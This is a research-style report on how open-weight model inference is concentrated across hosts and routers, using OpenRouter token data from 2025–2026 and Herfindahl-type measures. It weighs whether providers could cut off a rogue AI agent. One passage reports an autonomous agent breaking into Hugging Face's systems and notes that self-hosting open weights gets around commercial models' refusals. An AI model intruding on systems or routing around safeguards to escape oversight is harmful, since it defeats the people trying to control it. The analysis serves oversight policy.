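# How concentrated open-weight model inference is across hosts and routers

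## Hosts, routers and how concentration is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose lab, the organisation that trained it, has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, and customers usually pay for it by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The biggest open-weight models need more hardware than most users own, so most users send their requests to a host, a company that runs the model on machines it owns or rents and sells access to it. A lab that serves its own model is a first-party host, and any other company serving that model is a third-party host. Some users send their requests through a router (also called a gateway or aggregator), a company that takes requests through one account and passes each to one of several hosts.

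*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain under slightly different names. It notes that a host needs a contract with the lab to offer a closed model, whereas any firm with enough graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, can download an open model's weights and start selling.

Concentration matters for AI risk because no single developer can shut down an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) that runs on open weights. The lab can close its own service, but copies of the model elsewhere will keep working. If a few hosts and routers carried almost all the traffic, they could refuse to serve an agent that was doing harm.

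Researchers disagree on whether AI inference is concentrated among a few cloud providers. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that every reasoning step of a highly capable agent "must route through a small number of cloud providers globally". They call this the inference chokepoint, but concede that outsiders see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews the opposite view, that strong open-weight models have spread deployment beyond a few clouds, so rules aimed only at the largest clouds would miss deployment elsewhere. Much of the dispute depends on how many companies serve these models and how traffic is divided among them.

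### The path of one request

OpenRouter is a New York company that Demirer and colleagues call the leading aggregator. When a program sends it a request for an open-weight model, the request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the account. OpenRouter can reject the request before any host receives it. Its *errors and debugging* page lists a disabled key, an account out of credit and a moderation flag among the causes of failure.

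If the account passes, the router picks a host. According to OpenRouter's *provider routing* guide, it estimates from recent traffic what a good response would cost at each host, and accounts for speed, failures and how often the host rejects requests because it is full. The router then draws a host at random, weighted so that most traffic goes to hosts close to the best. Hosts far behind keep a small share so that the router can detect when they improve. When a request fails, the router draws again from the remaining hosts, so a host that is down or full may cause the user no more than a short delay.

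How traffic is split among a router's hosts therefore depends partly on the router's formula, and a new formula could change the split even if users' preferences stayed the same. A long list of hosts can also overstate the choice a given user has. Users can limit requests to certain hosts, exclude others, require hosts that retain no data, or turn off retries. Each of these settings shrinks the pool, and a request fails if no host in the pool can serve it.

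The chosen host then runs the model and sends the answer back through the router, but it can also refuse the request. Atlas Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for instance, lets the host suspend or end a customer's access without notice if the customer breaks the policy. Whom the host can single out depends on the key used for the request. By default, the request draws on capacity that OpenRouter shares among its users. A user can instead supply a key from their own account with the host ("bring your own key"), and the host can then close that account directly.

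If a host rents its machines, the data centre's owner can end the lease, but this would cut off all the host's customers at once because the owner deals with the host and not with each customer. Ansari cites an argument by Heim and colleagues that companies renting out computing power for training could keep records and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf, and thinks it also applies to inference. Ansari sees volume as the practical difficulty, because training customers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas inference involves a great many small requests, many of them written by programs.

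OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) give it wide discretion over access. It can close an account "for any reason or no reason, with or without notice". It may also block inputs it objects to, drop a model from its list, and cut a user off from a model when that model's provider asks. It tries to pass on the country each request came from, and it forbids users to reach models that a provider has closed to their country. Business customers have more protection under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), which ties termination to a breach or insolvency, although they can still lose access to a single model without notice if they violate that model's terms. Both documents state that each provider "retains sole control over access" to its model. For an open-weight model, this can hold only for the provider's own machines, because another host can run the same weights.

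Besanson and Celani (2026) argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* that a company that controls inference can do subtler things than refuse service outright. It can slow a customer down, return more errors, reduce how much text a model accepts, or steer requests elsewhere by default, all without changing the listed price. They are writing about competition policy and services that customers cannot easily replace. When an open-weight model has many hosts, slow service from one would mostly lead users to switch to another.

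### Without a router, or without a host

A user can skip the router and call a host directly with a key issued by that host, as DeepInfra, a third-party host, requires. Only the host and the owner of its data centre can then refuse service. But the user also loses the router's automatic retry, and if the host turns them away, they must have or open an account with another host. Ordinary software makes switching easy. For example, Hermes, an agent program from the AI company Nous Research, can hold keys for OpenRouter, Vercel's rival gateway and individual hosts, or use a model server on the user's own machine, according to Nous Research's *provider runtime* documentation.

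Running the model on one's own machines removes the host as well. No company then handles the requests, though a user who rents the machines still depends on their owner. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the software that people use to run models locally, finds that local inference reduces reliance on the big clouds but creates a new point of concentration where users download the models. This differs from depending on a host, because a user who already has the weights does not need to download them again for each request.

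In an incident from July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the response team used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attacker. The team first tried leading models through commercial services, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands and their safeguards treated the material as offensive hacking. It then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. The team had a legitimate purpose, but an attacker or an agent with enough hardware could avoid such refusals in the same way.

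### Four kinds of share

A token share is the fraction of all tokens, in a stated dataset and period, that one model, lab, host or router accounts for. These four kinds of share can differ widely. For example, if one model accounts for 90 percent of tokens and ten hosts split the traffic equally, use is concentrated in one model but hosting is not concentrated. Hosting is fully concentrated if ten equally popular models all run at a single host, and that company can then stop all of the traffic.

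Something like the first case appears in real data. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests for open-weight models through AI Ping, a Chinese measurement and routing service, in the last quarter of 2025. The leading entry, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models combined, drew 32 percent of the requests in their published sample, and the top five entries drew 87.4 percent. Yet 23 of the 29 hosts that AI Ping listed offered the leading entry. They warn against reading too much into a list of which hosts offer a model, since a host can offer a model that hardly anyone uses there. QwQ-32B, an older model from the Qwen family, had a fair number of hosts and little traffic. They see a concentration risk when a model has heavy use and few hosts.

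Published figures are confusing partly because some authors use "provider" to mean hosts and others use it to mean labs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computes a concentration index from "provider" shares at OpenRouter on July 20, 2026, the largest of which is 19 percent. The paper treats the result as a measure of competition among model developers and divides the same total between Chinese and American developers, so the shares appear to belong to labs. If so, they don't show how many hosts could refuse a request. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) is clearer about its units. It tracks the concentration of open models by model, developer and nation, but not by host.

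Router share is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody publishes the total. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1 percent of the inference market, counting open and closed models together. They also consider it "nearly impossible" to measure open-model use completely, since people can run these models locally. A host's share of OpenRouter's tokens is therefore its share of only a small and perhaps unusual part of the market.

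### The measures, with an example

Let n hosts have shares s₁, s₂, … sₙ, which are ordered from largest to smallest and add up to 1. Four measures summarise these shares.

- Top-k share, the combined share of the k largest hosts: C(k) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ
- Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares: H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²
- Effective number of hosts, the number of equal-sized hosts that would give the same index: N = 1/H
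- Coverage count, the smallest number of hosts that together carry a stated part q of the traffic: K(q) = the smallest k for which C(k) ≥ q

Suppose five hosts serve a model, with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its tokens.

| Host | Share | Running total, C(k) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0900 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0100 |
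| E | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.2850 |

The top-2 share is 70 percent and the top-3 share is 85 percent. The index is 0.285, so the effective number of hosts, meaning the number of equal-sized hosts that would give the same concentration, is 1/0.285, or about 3.5. The coverage count is two hosts for half the traffic, three for 80 percent and four for 95 percent.

Many economists multiply the index by 10,000, which turns 0.285 into 2,850. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on that scale, a threshold between the scores for five and six equal-sized firms.

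Published data often name only the largest firms and group the rest together. Akimitsu sums the squares of the named shares and leaves out the remainder, which treats it as countless tiny firms and gives a lower bound. If a source named only hosts A, B and C, the lower bound would be 0.2725. The upper bound, with a single company holding the missing 15 percent, would be 0.295. The effective number would then lie between 3.4 and 3.7, so the gap in the data affects the index only slightly. It affects the coverage count far more, because the last 15 percent could belong to one host or to a hundred.

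Studies also calculate the "effective number" in different ways. Li and colleagues use the exponential of −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which gives small shares more weight than the reciprocal of a concentration index does. Their formula gives 6.55 for their model families, while the reciprocal of their index, 0.202, gives about 5. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the reciprocal and reports 27.6 for AI models, but it calculates shares from the number of relationships in a supply network. According to the paper, weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

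The index alone can give the wrong idea of how easily access could be cut off. Because it squares each host's share, the largest hosts dominate it, and A and B account for 0.25 of the 0.285 in the example. But a user whom A and B refuse needs only one other host that has spare capacity and will accept the request. Compare a market of ten equal hosts with one in which a single host has 60 percent and forty others have 1 percent each. To interrupt 95 percent of the traffic, ten hosts must refuse in the first market and 36 in the second, even though the second looks far easier to control because its effective number is only 2.7, compared with 10 for the first.

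Even the coverage count understates how many companies would have to refuse service for a complete cut-off. If fifty hosts with 0.1 percent each replaced host E, the effective number would rise only from 3.51 to 3.54 and the count for 95 percent would stay at four, but 54 companies would have to refuse to cut off a determined user. Shared dependence lowers the number of decisions needed. If C, D and E in the original example all rented their machines from one company, three decisions would be enough to stop all five hosts. A router can cut off a user who has no other account with one decision, but only until that user opens another.

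## OpenRouter to the end of 2025: how many hosts offered each open model

The fullest public count of hosts covers OpenRouter up to December 2025. It comes from a paper by Demirer and colleagues at MIT, Boston University, Amazon and Microsoft, which replaced a preliminary study by one of the team, Fradkin (2025). The figures are out of date because hosts have since joined and left, and newer models have taken over much of the use. They still matter because they cover the year in which the number of hosts multiplied and the best-known open models each became available from a dozen or more companies.

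### A dataset made from web pages

OpenRouter gives each model a page that lists the hosts offering it, with their prices, speeds and rules on keeping data. The page also shows how many tokens the model processed over the previous 90 days. Demirer and colleagues scraped these pages and took older copies from the Internet Archive, which saves past versions of websites. Their record starts in July 2023, has gaps until January 2025, and is daily after that.

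Data on individual hosts starts even later. Up to April 2025, the dataset includes only each model's total tokens and its price at the one host OpenRouter advertised for it. After April, it includes each host's price, and token counts for each model's top ten hosts.

A Herfindahl index for one model's hosts would be close to exact without separate figures for the hosts outside the top ten, even for a model with 20 hosts. Their combined tokens equal the model's total minus the top ten's, and none of them should be larger than the tenth host. The number of hosts needed to cover 95 percent of tokens would be less certain if the top ten carried less than that.

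Demirer and colleagues used the host-level token data to estimate how strongly use responds to price, with 32,539 observations that each cover one host, one model and one day. The concentration indexes they discuss compare models and labs, not hosts. Their second dataset, from Microsoft's Azure cloud, can't be used to measure concentration across hosts either, because Microsoft runs every model in it.

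OpenRouter's users are also unusual. Most are app developers, many at young companies, and programming made up nearly half of the tokens late in 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as buyers who want the option to switch, and notes that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent, as are the labs' own consumer products. This could bias counts of hosts as well as tokens, because a host that sells only through long contracts has little reason to join OpenRouter, so the dataset may miss it. Coverage of models is probably better, since Demirer and colleagues believe that OpenRouter lists nearly every model that developers can call over the internet.

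### From 27 hosts to 90

| Month | Hosts ever observed | Added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 27 | |
| February 2025 | 39 | 4.0 |
| April 2025 | 48 | 4.5 |
| December 2025 | 90 | 5.3 |

The number of hosts more than tripled in 13 months, and the pace of entry rose a little along the way. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to newcomers offering open models. (Their introduction dates the figure of 27 to early 2025, but their detailed account places it in November 2024.)

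These counts are cumulative, so they can't fall. A host that joined in March and closed in June is still among the 90 in December. The 90 also include companies such as Anthropic that serve only closed models, so somewhat fewer hosts served open models.

The early figures have a different weakness. If the data before April 2025 showed only the advertised host of each model, they would omit any host that OpenRouter didn't advertise for at least one model. Part of the later growth would then come from better data. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell how large this effect is, but the possibility makes the 90 more trustworthy than the 27, and the tripling less certain than either.

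Other counts from late 2025 are lower than 90. Nagle and Yue report that over 60 hosts were connected to OpenRouter in November. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives over 70 in the web edition and over 60 in the paper edition. These are round minimums and presumably count hosts that were connected at the time, so as many as 20 or 30 of the 90 may have left by the end of the year.

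Some of the difference could also come from what each team counts as a host. Nagle and Yue, for instance, list Google's American, European and global services as three providers of one Claude model. Google could shut down all three, so they should count as one host when assessing who could cut off access.

Even a connected host may receive no requests. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) reports that 82 of the 103 listed hosts had observed traffic on 26 August 2026. For December 2025, "more than 60" is a safer estimate than 90 of how many companies were ready to take requests through OpenRouter.

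Three of the paper's four authors published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, this time using only OpenRouter data, but it does not appear to update the count. In the abstract, Demirer and colleagues write that the number of hosts has "grown sharply", without giving a new figure. A passage that the blogger asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* tracks the intelligence of the models in use only to the end of 2025. The authors seem to have kept their original period, and 90 remains their latest known count.

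### How many hosts each open model had

A host usually offers only part of the catalogue, so the total number of hosts is a poor measure of how many offer any one model. Demirer and colleagues therefore also counted the hosts of each model over the 30 days from 7 November to 6 December 2025.

| Hosts offering the model | Number of open models |
|---|---|
| One | 137 |
| Two | 32 |
| Three to nine | no figure in the text |
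| Ten or more | 14 |

The three groups with figures add up to 183 models, so models with a single host made up at most 75 percent of the total. Their share would fall below half only if more than 91 models had between three and nine hosts. The paper refers to "several" models with three or more hosts, which suggests far fewer than that, so most open models probably had one host.

The 14 most widely hosted models, however, had more listings than the 137 single-host models combined, where a listing is one host offering one model. The single-host models account for 137 listings. The top 14 account for at least 140, and the actual total is higher because some of them had over 20 hosts each.

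Two other studies support the upper end of this range. In September 2025, Nagle and Yue found that the most widely hosted open model on OpenRouter had 19 hosts, and that DeepSeek-V3 had 16. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 29 hosts on AI Ping, the Chinese routing service, offered at least one DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were therefore widely available beyond OpenRouter and beyond hosts that seek Western developers.

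The number of single-host models is less reliable. Demirer and colleagues cleaned and merged many model names by hand because the raw data often listed the same model under several names. If they missed a duplicate, a model with two hosts would be counted as two models with one host each.

At the low end, closed models had about as many hosts as open models, but at the high end they had far fewer. Most closed models had one host, usually the lab itself. Thirty had two, mainly OpenAI models sold by both OpenAI and Microsoft, and a few had three to five. The number of hosts for a closed model depends on how many companies its lab allows to offer it, while for an open model it depends on how many companies find it worthwhile to do so.

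### Why most open models had a single host

None of these studies tests why so few companies served the typical open model, but their other findings suggest that weak demand explains most of it. A host that adds a model has to set aside machines for it and recovers the cost only if enough requests arrive. In December 2025, the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, open and closed together, took around 60 percent of all tokens. Demirer and colleagues had by then observed 651 models, 434 of them open. Some had since disappeared, but hundreds shared the remaining 40 percent, so for many of them a second host would have been competing for very little business.

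A company considering becoming the second host of an obscure model could expect a small market and would probably also earn less per token. Nagle and Yue find that open models with more hosts tend to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price is weak (−0.23) and doesn't prove that entry lowers prices.

The leading models also changed quickly. None of the top ten in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. A host could spend a few weeks preparing a model and lose its users a few months later. The 30-day window must also have included some models released so recently that other hosts had not had time to add them.

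Many of the 434 open models were variants of others, such as models trained further for a particular task or small models trained to imitate large ones. Li and colleagues found that hosts on AI Ping offered the base versions of Qwen models more widely than the versions tuned to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. They conclude that hosts support general versions first. An application may therefore need a version that few hosts offer, even when many hosts offer other models in the same family.

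Having only one host therefore affects users of an open model differently from users of a closed one. If the only host of an open model drops it, users lose access until another company hosts it or they rent machines and run it themselves, but neither requires the first host's permission. Many could also switch to a similar model with more hosts, though this would take some work. Most firms in the Azure data that used several models still sent nearly all their requests to one.

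### Why the widely hosted models matter more

The 14 models with ten or more hosts matter most when considering whether access could be cut off, because they probably carried much of the open-model traffic. This is an inference, since Demirer and colleagues give no token total for the group. It is consistent with Li and colleagues' data from AI Ping, where the most heavily used models tended to have many hosts, although the relationship was loose.

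A more direct reason is that someone who wants an AI agent to keep running, whatever any one company decides, can choose the model and would pick a capable one with many hosts. If a strong model was available from 20 hosts, the fact that the typical open model had one would not reassure a regulator much.

But those 20 hosts were not equally good substitutes. For open models with more than two hosts, Demirer and colleagues compared each host's speed with that of the slowest host of the same model. About 14 percent of hosts produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest. Hosts differed less in how much text a model could take in at once, and about 44 percent offered identical limits.

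Quality also varied between hosts, at least in later tests. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested competing hosts of six open models on the same tasks. It used a router but fixed each request to one host and turned off automatic retry. On a short set of multi-step maths problems, 11 hosts of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40 and 75 percent. One host of that model came close to the others on knowledge questions but did far worse on multi-step reasoning. Price barely predicted accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.05. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best one.

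The list of adequate hosts also changed over time. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round, each time looking for the cheapest reliable host within five points of the best. That host changed in 4 of 17 combinations by the second round and in 2 of 18 by the third. Some hosts had left, some had begun limiting requests, some had recovered from poor availability, and a few had become less accurate.

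An agent working through a long task can barely use a host that fails at multi-step reasoning, so even the most popular models probably had fewer usable hosts for demanding jobs than the number listed. The tests cover too few models to estimate the difference, and a user who had lost every better option might still accept a slow or error-prone host.

### Shares by model are not shares by host

Aubakirova and colleagues had better data than anyone outside OpenRouter. They used records of billions of requests, mostly from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The records included the time, model, host and number of tokens for each request, but not the text of the request or answer.

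The study's best-known finding is that use spread out among open models. Aubakirova and colleagues report that two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, together accounted for over half of open-model tokens early in the period. By late 2025, no model had more than 25 percent, and five to seven models shared most of the use. They date the DeepSeek peak to late 2024, but DeepSeek did not release R1 until January 2025, so the pair's peak must have come in early 2025.

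DeepSeek was still well ahead over the whole period. Its models handled 14.37 trillion tokens, compared with 5.59 trillion for Qwen, 3.96 trillion for Meta's Llama and 2.92 trillion for Mistral. The next six labs had between 0.8 and 1.7 trillion each. DeepSeek handled about 43 percent of the top ten's total, and the Herfindahl index among the ten was about 0.24, equivalent to 4.2 labs of equal size.

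These shares are a doubtful guide to usage outside OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a "representative lens" on worldwide use, but they work for OpenRouter or for one of its investors. Demirer and colleagues, who have no such stake, warn against reading its market shares as global ones, and their caution seems right because its users are unusual. Even within OpenRouter, estimates of the share of traffic that went to open models differ. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third in late 2025, while Demirer and colleagues give 25 percent for December. Nagle and Yue find an average of 21 percent between May and September.

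Even exact model shares would not show how many companies could have cut off access. Suppose one model takes all the open-model tokens and ten hosts split them equally. The index is 1 for models and 0.1 for hosts. A year later, four models have 25 percent each, and each runs only at the lab that made it. The index for models falls to 0.25, but the index for hosts rises to 0.25 as the effective number of hosts drops from ten to four. If the original ten hosts had split the tokens for all four models equally, the index for hosts would have stayed at 0.1.

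DeepSeek's decline from over half of open-model tokens is compatible with hosting becoming either more or less concentrated. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts in September 2025, so the traffic it lost may have come from a widely hosted model. Some of the newcomers that gained, such as MiniMax's M2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, won large shares within weeks of release, when fewer hosts may have been ready to serve them. Hosting could therefore have become more concentrated while the choice of models widened. OpenRouter's request records identify the host, so its staff could have checked whether this happened, but the paper edition gives market shares for models and labs, not hosts.

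## OpenRouter's tokens by host in August and November 2026

By 2026 OpenRouter was publishing how many tokens each host processed, so outsiders could work out what only its staff could have checked a year earlier. Open models' share of the platform's tokens, estimated at between a fifth and a third in 2025, had meanwhile grown to a majority. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a compilation of OpenRouter's daily counts for the ten largest labs, shows closed models leading 60 to 40 in March 2026 and the reverse by mid-June. Use of both rose over those months, but use of open models rose much faster.

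Chinese labs supplied most of the growth. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), their models rose from 15 to 52 percent of tracked tokens in the year to mid-April. Codesota attributes this to price, since the labs that gained share often charged less than a dollar per million tokens. The Chinese share is not quite the same as the open-weight share, because Alibaba and some other Chinese labs also sell models without releasing the weights.

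### How Vantage collects the counts

OpenRouter gives every host a public page with a chart of the tokens that host has processed. Vantage, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, copies these charts every day, along with the breakdown by model. The token counts are therefore OpenRouter's own observations rather than estimates, though outsiders can't audit them.

The dollar figures are estimates. Vantage multiplies each host's tokens by its prices, which requires knowing the split between input (the text a user sends) and output (the text the model writes), because hosts charge more for output. Vantage uses the split OpenRouter publishes for a host and model where there is one. Otherwise it uses the model's average across all its hosts, or assumes 80 percent input if there is no average. The default series uses listed prices. A second series accounts for discounts on repeated input,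 which make a difference of more than tenfold for some hosts.

OpenRouter also publishes rankings of models, and the weekly token totals for models and hosts should match. Vantage lists DeepSeek's own service at 1.03 trillion tokens and a 3.5 percent share on 9 November, so the whole platform handled about 29 trillion that day. Repeating this calculation for each of the seven days to 15 November and adding the results gives about 211 trillion. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reports 211.0 trillion for the same week in its weekly review of the rankings, *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*. The host and model counts therefore agreed closely, at least until 16 November.

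### The table for 26 August

The 82 hosts with traffic on 26 August 2026 processed 18.44 trillion tokens between them, by Vantage's count. (One of the 21 idle hosts is called FakeProvider, presumably a leftover from testing.)

| Group | Hosts | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stealth" | 1 label | 4.00 | 21.7% |
| Hosts that mainly serve closed models | 8 | 4.02 | 21.8% |
| All other hosts | 73 | 10.42 | 56.5% |
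| Total | 82 | 18.44 | 100% |

Stealth is the name under which OpenRouter lists models whose makers want to test them anonymously. OpenRouter's *Providers* (2026), a list of hosts from 1 May, shows Stealth with one free model and without the "No training" label that most hosts carry.

Labs usually reveal later which anonymous models are theirs. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* traces three anonymous models of 2026 to their labs: Owl Alpha to Meituan in April, Ox Alpha to Zhipu in August, and Space Bunny Alpha to MiniMax in September. Ox Alpha was Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. It topped the rankings before its free test closed, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手*, which covers the week to 6 September. Ox Alpha therefore probably accounts for most of the 4 trillion Stealth tokens on 26 August. Zhipu may well have run the model on its own service, which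 OpenRouter lists as Z.AI, but nobody has published which host ran it.

A simple way to isolate open-model hosting is to exclude Stealth and the eight hosts that mainly serve closed models: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's two services (Vertex and AI Studio), Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. Because this rule sorts traffic by host, it errs in both directions. It excludes the open-model traffic that Google, Amazon and Microsoft host. It keeps all of Alibaba's traffic, some of which went to closed versions of Qwen, and all the traffic of Relace, a company that makes specialised coding models.

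The 73 remaining hosts divided their 10.42 trillion tokens as follows.

| Host | Tokens (billions) | Share | Running total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 1,610 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0.0239 |
| Tencent | 1,030 | 9.9% | 25.3% | 0.0098 |
| Nvidia | 978 | 9.4% | 34.7% | 0.0088 |
| DeepSeek | 876 | 8.4% | 43.1% | 0.0071 |
| Z.AI | 575 | 5.5% | 48.6% | 0.0030 |
| Novita | 571 | 5.5% | 54.1% | 0.0030 |
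| GMICloud | 538 | 5.2% | 59.3% | 0.0027 |
| DeepInfra | 528 | 5.1% | 64.3% | 0.0026 |
| SiliconFlow | 397 | 3.8% | 68.1% | 0.0015 |
| Relace | 368 | 3.5% | 71.7% | 0.0012 |
| StreamLake | 334 | 3.2% | 74.9% | 0.0010 |
| Alibaba | 259 | 2.5% | 77.4% | 0.0006 |
| CoreWeave | 227 | 2.2% | 79.5% | 0.0005 |
| Poolside | 221 | 2.1% | 81.7% | 0.0005 |
| Next 14 hosts | 1,403 | 13.5% | 95.1% | 0.0016 |
| Last 45 hosts | 509 | 4.9% | 100% | 0.0001 |
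| Sum | 10,423 | 100% | | 0.068 |

The four largest hosts serve 43 percent of the traffic. The Herfindahl index is 0.068, well under the US threshold of 0.18 for a highly concentrated market, and the effective number of hosts is 14.8. Six hosts serve half the traffic, 14 serve 80 percent and 28 serve 95 percent.

Most changes to the rule barely move these figures, but the treatment of Stealth matters a great deal.

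| Variation | Index | Effective number of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The rule as stated | 0.068 | 14.8 |
| Keep the eight mainly closed hosts | 0.057 | 17.6 |
| Also drop Alibaba and Relace | 0.075 | 13.4 |
| Count Stealth's tokens as Z.AI's | 0.134 | 7.4 |

In the last case, Z.AI alone would have 32 percent and the top four hosts 57 percent. Three or four hosts would cover half the traffic, 11 would cover 80 percent and 25 would cover 95 percent. The effective number of open-model hosts on that day could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to about 18. Most of this uncertainty is due to one anonymous, free model that disappeared within days.

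A single day is also a small sample, and the choice of day affects which hosts lead much more than it affects the degree of concentration. By Vantage's count, DeepSeek's own service processed 257 billion tokens on 25 August, 876 billion on 26 August and 193 billion on 28 August. Using the 25 August figure would have put DeepSeek 12th among the 73 instead of fourth, but the index would have been almost the same, at 0.069.

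### Tencent's lost 34 points

For 27 November, Vantage lists only the 15 largest hosts and counts closed and open models together. Its token counts and shares are not fully consistent, since dividing a host's tokens by its share gives a platform total that varies by host.

| Host | Tokens (trillions) | Share | Implied total (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6.16 | 16.7% | 36.9 |
| Tencent | 4.59 | 12.5% | 36.7 |
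| DeepInfra | 2.70 | 7.8% | 34.6 |
| Wafer | 1.88 | 5.3% | 35.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.67 | 4.9% | 34.1 |
| Google Vertex | 1.07 | 3.8% | 28.2 |
| Nvidia | 0.98 | 2.7% | 36.4 |

The cause seems to be that some token counts are incomplete. Vantage's page for DeepInfra attributes all 2.70 trillion of its tokens to nine models, although DeepInfra offered 73 models in May. For 26 August, the same page lists 473.5 billion tokens where the full table lists 527.7 billion, and only the larger number fits the 2.9 percent share printed beside it. The shares therefore appear to be based on complete counts, while the token column appears to omit the smaller models of hosts that offer many models. There is no gap for DeepSeek, which served two models. The shares are the better figures to use, and they imply a total of nearly 37 trillion tokens for the day, twice that of late August.

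The 15 shares add up to 68.1 percent, and their squares add up to 0.060. Each of the missing hosts had at most 1.7 percent, the share of the fifteenth host, so together they can add at most 0.005 to the sum of squares. The all-host index for 27 November was therefore between 0.060 and 0.065, which corresponds to an effective number of 15 to 17 hosts.

A week earlier, on 20 November, Tencent had 46.6 percent, calculated from its 34.1-percentage-point fall over the next seven days. That share alone contributes 0.217 to the index, and the known shares of DeepSeek, DeepInfra, OpenAI and three others raise the minimum to 0.22. No other host had much more than 3.8 percent, so the index was at most about 0.24. Taken at face value, these shares give OpenRouter between four and five effective hosts on 20 November and three times as many a week later.

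Tencent's surge seems at first to reflect the popular launch of a cheap new model. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) dates the release to Monday 16 November. The platform total implied by Vantage's shares was 32 trillion tokens that day, between 52 and 57 trillion from 17 to 20 November, and about 35 trillion on the 21st.

But the model rankings show no such surge. *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026), an article in a Chinese business daily, puts the platform's total at 252 trillion tokens for 23 to 29 November, up 20 percent from the week before. That implies about 210 trillion for 16 to 22 November. Vantage's daily totals for those same seven days add up to about 315 trillion, which is 105 trillion more. The two counts had matched almost exactly the previous week.

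The rankings don't show users leaving Tencent either. 宋 reports that use of Tencent's new model, Hy4 flash, rose by 47 percent to 26.6 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November, which implies about 18 trillion in the week before. Vantage's growth figures give Tencent 24 trillion tokens on 20 November alone, which is more than the model's implied total for that whole earlier week.

The unexplained 105 trillion tokens average 26 trillion a day over the four-day surge, which is roughly all the volume that Vantage recorded for Tencent on 20 November. OpenRouter says its ranking data cover public models and count input and output tokens together. Tencent or a very large customer may have run the extra volume through a listing that the public rankings omit, or Tencent's host page may have had a counting error in the days after the launch. The published data can't distinguish between these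 explanations, but an error seems at least as likely because the volume appeared and vanished so abruptly.

Either way, ordinary use of public models did not produce the 46.6 percent. Judging by the rankings, Tencent's real share that week was more like 10 or 15 percent, and the all-host index was well under 0.1. Someone who sampled only the 20 November host table would have concluded that one company could switch off nearly half the platform.

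### Free offers

Users have little reason to economise on a free model, so it can handle far more tokens than it would if they had to pay. On 26 August, Vantage credited hosts including Stealth, Nvidia, Poolside, Thinking Machines and Liquid with tokens but no revenue. Together they handled 5.2 trillion tokens, 28 percent of the day's total. Nvidia was the third-largest open-model host in the August table, and all five models it offered in May were free. Free models' share was probably at least 28 percent, since some hosts offered free versions of certain models while charging for others.

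MiniMax's M3.1 Flash offers the clearest comparison of usage before and after a model stopped being free. The model, which started out anonymously as Space Bunny Alpha, drew 13.70 trillion tokens in its last free week. DoNews reports that it drew 6.23 trillion in its first paid week, about 55 percent less, and 3.38 trillion two weeks later, about a quarter of the free volume. Some users may have left for newer models rather than because of the price.

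Use of the paid GLM-5.3-Flash doubled to 12.4 trillion tokens in the week after the model's free listing, Ox Alpha, closed, though much of the increase could be people switching from the free listing to the paid one.

Tencent repeatedly offered free periods before its November launch. OpenRouter announced in *Hy3 preview (free)* (2026) that the model's free listing would end on 8 May. Tencent released the finished Hy3 in July, and Willison (2026) noted that day in *tencent/Hy3* that it would be free on OpenRouter until 21 July. The free version led the rankings for a second consecutive week from 13 to 19 July, according to 东方财富网's *调用量连续八周增长！中国大模型单周包揽全球前五 腾讯Hy3 (free)蝉联第一* (2026).

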